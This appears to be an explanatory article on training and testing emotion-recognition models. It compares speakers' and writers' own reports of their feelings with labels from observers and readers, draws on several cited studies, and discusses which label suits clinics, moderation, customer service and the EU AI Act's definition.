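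A larger dataset also doesn't correct for self-selection. Suppose people are sad in 10% of their waking moments, and they post in 1% of sad moments but only 0.2% of others. Then 36% of posts will come from sad moments. Collecting 33 million posts instead of 33,000 would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be more than three times the true 10%. A model trained on those posts would predict sadness far too often in people who were not moved to post.

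Among the phone studies, StudentLife, GLOBEM, DiversityOne, LifeSnaps and EmoPhone all drew mainly or entirely on university students, who are easy for university researchers to recruit. Pooling these datasets would yield many reports, but hardly any from retired people. Singh and colleagues list two datasets from hospital workers, TILES and NURSE, and one from office workers, SWEET, but all three asked mainly about stress.

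## What models learn from each kind of label

Self-reports are hard to collect, so most developers train models on labels that observers assign from what they see or hear. This would matter much less if these models could also predict self-reports. El-Tawil and colleagues tested this for speech.

### Training on listeners, testing on speakers

One study trained three models on listeners' ratings from MSP-Podcast, then tested them on two datasets whose speakers had rated themselves. WavLM works from the sound of the voice, while Longformer and ModernBERT work from the transcript. In IEMOCAP, the first test dataset, actors rated 2,411 of their own turns while watching the recordings. In MuSE, the second, 28 people answered questions aloud, such as what they felt most grateful for, and rated their valence and arousal after each answer.

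The table shows the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) for two of the models.

| Test | WavLM against observers | WavLM against self-reports | ModernBERT against observers | ModernBERT against self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, arousal | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| IEMOCAP, arousal | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

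WavLM was fairly good at predicting how excited the MuSE speakers sounded to strangers, but its predictions were almost unrelated to how excited the speakers said they were. Self-reported valence was easier to predict, with the two text models scoring around 0.3.

The way MuSE collected its self-reports may explain some of this. Speakers gave one rating for each answer of about two minutes, whereas observers rated segments of about 12 seconds. Someone who started nervously and then relaxed had to sum up both states in one number. El-Tawil and colleagues also had the models rate each segment and averaged those ratings over the whole answer, but WavLM still scored about zero on arousal.

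Human observers predicted the speakers' self-reports no better than the models did. Their ratings, averaged over each answer, had a CCC of 0.35 with the speakers' own for valence and −0.18 for arousal. A model that copied the observers perfectly would get those scores. The best models had already reached 0.35 for valence, after some extra training on the IEMOCAP actors' self-reports, so imitating observers more closely would not have helped them. On IEMOCAP, by contrast, observers and actors agreed on valence with a CCC of 0.78 and the best model reached only 0.42, so a model that imitated observers more closely would probably also predict the actors' self-reports better.

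Predictions came much closer to the self-reports when the speaker was talking about something important to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, score each sample from 1 to 5 for how much its content seemed to matter to the speaker, based partly on whether the event was real or hypothetical. The same model's valence predictions in MuSE had a CCC of 0.8 for samples it had scored 5, 0.49 for those scored 4, and near zero for those scored 1 or 2. In IEMOCAP the figures were 0.7, 0.65 and about 0.25.

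This makes sense, since whether someone would like to be famous (another MuSE question) probably reveals little about their mood. But the speakers didn't rate how much each topic mattered to them, and the researchers checked only a tenth of the language model's scores for obvious errors. The model may have given high scores to the answers whose emotion was plainest in the text, which would also be the easiest to predict.

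The spread of feelings could have the same effect. El-Tawil and colleagues point out that significance and valence were almost uncorrelated in MuSE (r = 0.01), but significant answers could still carry stronger feelings, whether positive or negative. If people rate talk about a bereavement 2 for valence, talk about a new baby 8 and small talk 5, significance has no correlation with valence, but the ratings of the significant answers vary far more, and a wider spread usually raises a CCC.

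### Ratings made in order and at random

How researchers collect observers' labels also affects how closely those labels match self-reports. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues, 2019), eight crowd workers rated every MuSE segment in each of two conditions. In one, workers heard segments from different people's answers in random order, and in the other, they heard each answer's segments in sequence.

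Workers who heard the segments in sequence gave ratings closer to the speakers' own than workers who heard them in random order. In recordings made after the exam period, the average gap fell from 1.82 to 1.67 points for arousal and from 1.20 to 1.12 for valence. These gains are statistically significant but small. The workers who heard the segments in sequence also agreed with one another significantly less. A project that judged its labels by agreement alone would therefore have chosen random order and ended up with labels further from what the speakers reported.

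Jaiswal and colleagues then trained models to predict both sets of ratings from the audio of single segments. For valence, the average error was 1.13 on the random-order labels and 1.20 on the other set, a significant difference. For arousal, the error was higher on the random-order labels (1.00 against 0.91), but that difference could be due to chance.

They suggest that the random-order raters had the same information as the model, a single segment with nothing before it. When they also gave the models the four preceding segments, arousal error fell by 10.5% on the labels made in sequence and by 4.4% on the random-order ones, which fits this suggestion. For valence, the two improvements were about equal.

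Differences in label spread may be a simpler explanation for the valence result. On both scales, the set of labels with the larger spread also had the larger error. In all four cases the error was bigger than the standard deviation that Jaiswal and colleagues report for the labels (for example, 1.13 against 0.95 for random-order valence), so a program that ignored the audio and always guessed the average rating would have done slightly better. These errors are therefore poor evidence about which labels a model can learn.

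### Training on people's own labels

Developers can also train directly on self-reports when they have enough of them. Alvarez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained the same types of model on GoEmotions, which readers labeled, and on Vent, where writers labeled their own posts. The best F1 was 0.57 on GoEmotions and 0.21 on Vent. These scores are not a fair comparison of readers' and writers' labels, because the Vent models had to choose among 88 emotions and the GoEmotions models among 28. The GoEmotions data the researchers used also left out comments on which no two raters agreed, while the Vent data still included posts whose labels were hard to guess.

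A more informative test used the 2,640 Vent posts that readers had also labelled. The model had learned only from writers' labels, but its predictions matched the readers' labels (F1 of 0.25) better than the writers' (0.18). A writer's label depends partly on things the post leaves out, and the model can learn only what the text conveys, which is also all that readers see. The comparison favours readers somewhat because five people labelled each post, which gave the model several answers to match, but the model also predicted the writers' labels better than the readers did (0.18 against 0.15).

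Bagdon and colleagues found the same small advantage when they trained a model on authors' labels for 5,760 social media posts and tested it on 1,440 others. The model's F1 against the emotion that authors said they had expressed was 0.51, compared with 0.48 for a vote of three readers, a difference that could be chance. In about a tenth of the posts, the main emotion the author had felt was not the main one they expressed. On those posts, the model's F1 was 0.21 lower than usual and the readers' was 0.25 lower, so training on authors' labels did little to prevent the drop. Giving the model the author's private description of the event in place of the post raised its overall F1 to 0.60, so the posts lacked some of the information that helps identify the emotion.

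Another option is to train one model on both kinds of label, so that what it learns about one can help with the other. Zhang, Essl and Mower Provost tried this in *Automatic Recognition of Self-Reported and Perceived Emotion* (2016), using 967 IEMOCAP turns labeled by both the actor and outside listeners. Separate classifiers trained on voice and facial movement scored an F1 of 0.57 on the actors' labels and 0.53 on the listeners'. Self-reports were easier to predict here, although the actors ticked slightly more emotions per turn, which tends to raise F1.

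Joint training, combined with better representations of the voice and face, raised both scores to about 0.59. Across all turns, only the gains on listeners' labels were statistically significant. On turns where the actor had ticked a single emotion, the combined method also did significantly better on the actors' labels. Joint training reduced the number of turns on which the model got one label right and the other wrong, but not the number on which it got both wrong. It made the two predictions match more often, which helps only where the actor and listeners agreed. On the 14% of turns where the actor had ticked more than one emotion, the combined method lowered the average score on the actors' labels from 0.62 to 0.58.

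Bodily signals may not favour self-reports, even though they come from the person who has the feeling. *Annotation Matters*, a 2019 study, compares how well models recognise intended, self-reported and observed emotion from physiology. It suggests that a person's surroundings, experience and cognitive ability can bias self-reports, and that people may not notice their true state. Such comparisons may also favour intended labels, because an intended label is usually the same for everyone who gets the same stimulus. A model may therefore only have to recognise how bodies react to that stimulus, whatever each person feels about it.

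### Why the easier label is not the truer one

A label is easy to predict if it depends on things the model can measure and raters apply it consistently, even if it is wrong about what the person felt. If raters called every loud clip "angry" and every quiet one "calm", a model that measured only volume would predict every label correctly.

Observers' labels are usually averaged over several raters, which removes some noise, and the raters hear much the same signal as the model. Often the same raters label the training and test data, as in Truong and colleagues' study of gamers. A self-report comes from one person, who uses the scale in their own way. If such reports have a reliability of 0.5, even a model that read feelings perfectly would correlate with them at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. A low score against self-reports can therefore come from noisy reports, a feeling that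 left no trace in the recording, or a bad model, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

A high score on observers' labels is just as hard to interpret. Call the model's predictions M, the observers' labels O and the self-reports S. If we know the correlations r<sub>MO</sub> and r<sub>OS</sub>, the third one must lie within these limits:

r<sub>MS</sub> = r<sub>MO</sub> × r<sub>OS</sub> ± √((1 − r<sub>MO</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>OS</sub>²))

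Suppose a model's predictions correlate at 0.8 with observers' labels, and those labels correlate at 0.35 with self-reports. The model's correlation with self-reports could then be anywhere from −0.28 to 0.84. It would be 0.28, the middle of that range, if the predictions held no information about the speakers' self-reports beyond what they share with the observers' labels. The range is wide because a model might, in principle, detect signs of feeling that observers miss, and only a test against self-reports can show whether it does.

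### Choosing a label for the job

A clinic tracking symptoms such as low mood needs to know how the patient feels, so developers should at least test models for this use on self-reports. A test on observers' labels can hide a model's errors when observers make similar ones. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) ran common emotion tools on about 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network whose users tag each post with their mood. All the tools mistook negative posts for positive ones, or the reverse, more often when the author was a man. In a separate set of 1,001 descriptions of events, outside annotators also misidentified men's emotions more often, 27.8% of the time compared with 23.6% for women.

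An error like this can look like a real difference in mood. If a tool misses a fraction e of women's sad posts and e + Δ of men's, and both groups are equally sad, the women will seem sadder by

(1 − e) / (1 − (e + Δ)) − 1

If a tool misses a mood in 40% of the women who feel it and 50% of the men, it would find that mood 20% more often in women (0.6 / 0.5 − 1) even when both feel it equally often. For comparison, Smirnov and colleagues cite a study in which anxiety on social media rose by 20% after the election of a Spanish prime minister. The false difference would exceed 10% in nearly half of their combinations of tool and mood. Training on self-reports might not remove it, because some men may put less of their feeling into words.

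Observers' labels have a medical use. Zhang, Essl and Mower Provost point out that some illnesses impair people's ability to read emotion in others, and a therapist treating such a patient needs to know what most people would perceive.

Content moderators mostly care how readers will react to a post, so readers' labels suit them if those readers understand its language. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of emotion software and African American Vernacular English, used only annotators from the community that speaks the dialect to decide the labels of the tweets written most strongly in it. Moderators looking for users in distress need to know what the writer feels instead. *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (2022) compares writers' and readers' labels for Japanese posts and reports that readers tended to underestimate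 the writers' emotions, especially anger and trust. A model trained on those readers' labels would overlook some of the users whose emotions they underestimated.

In customer service, the right label depends on what the company is deciding. To send shouting callers to senior staff, it needs to know only how they sound, but to find out whether its apologies work, it needs customers' own reports of how they feel. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, gratitude made up 23.5% of the emotions annotators found in customers' replies to an apology. But the annotators often saw gratitude where the customer reported none, so a company that tuned its replies to such labels might get polite thanks from people who were still annoyed.

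The EU AI Act's definition in *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* concerns felt emotion, because it covers systems meant to identify or infer people's emotions from biometric data. It excludes detecting readily apparent expressions unless someone uses them to infer emotion. If a company trained a system on listeners' labels and sold it as a detector of angry employees, the system would probably meet the definition, even though the labels record only how people sounded. The law firm CMS, in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, lists call centres that track employees' emotions by webcam or voice among the banned uses, while systems that infer emotion from written text are outside the ban.

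For acted speech, the actor's feelings hardly matter, and labels of intended or perceived emotion are usually enough. But labels from acted speech may prepare models poorly for other tasks, even when the speakers supply the labels. After El-Tawil and colleagues trained WavLM further on the IEMOCAP actors' self-reports, its CCC with MuSE speakers' self-reported valence fell from 0.26 to 0.04.
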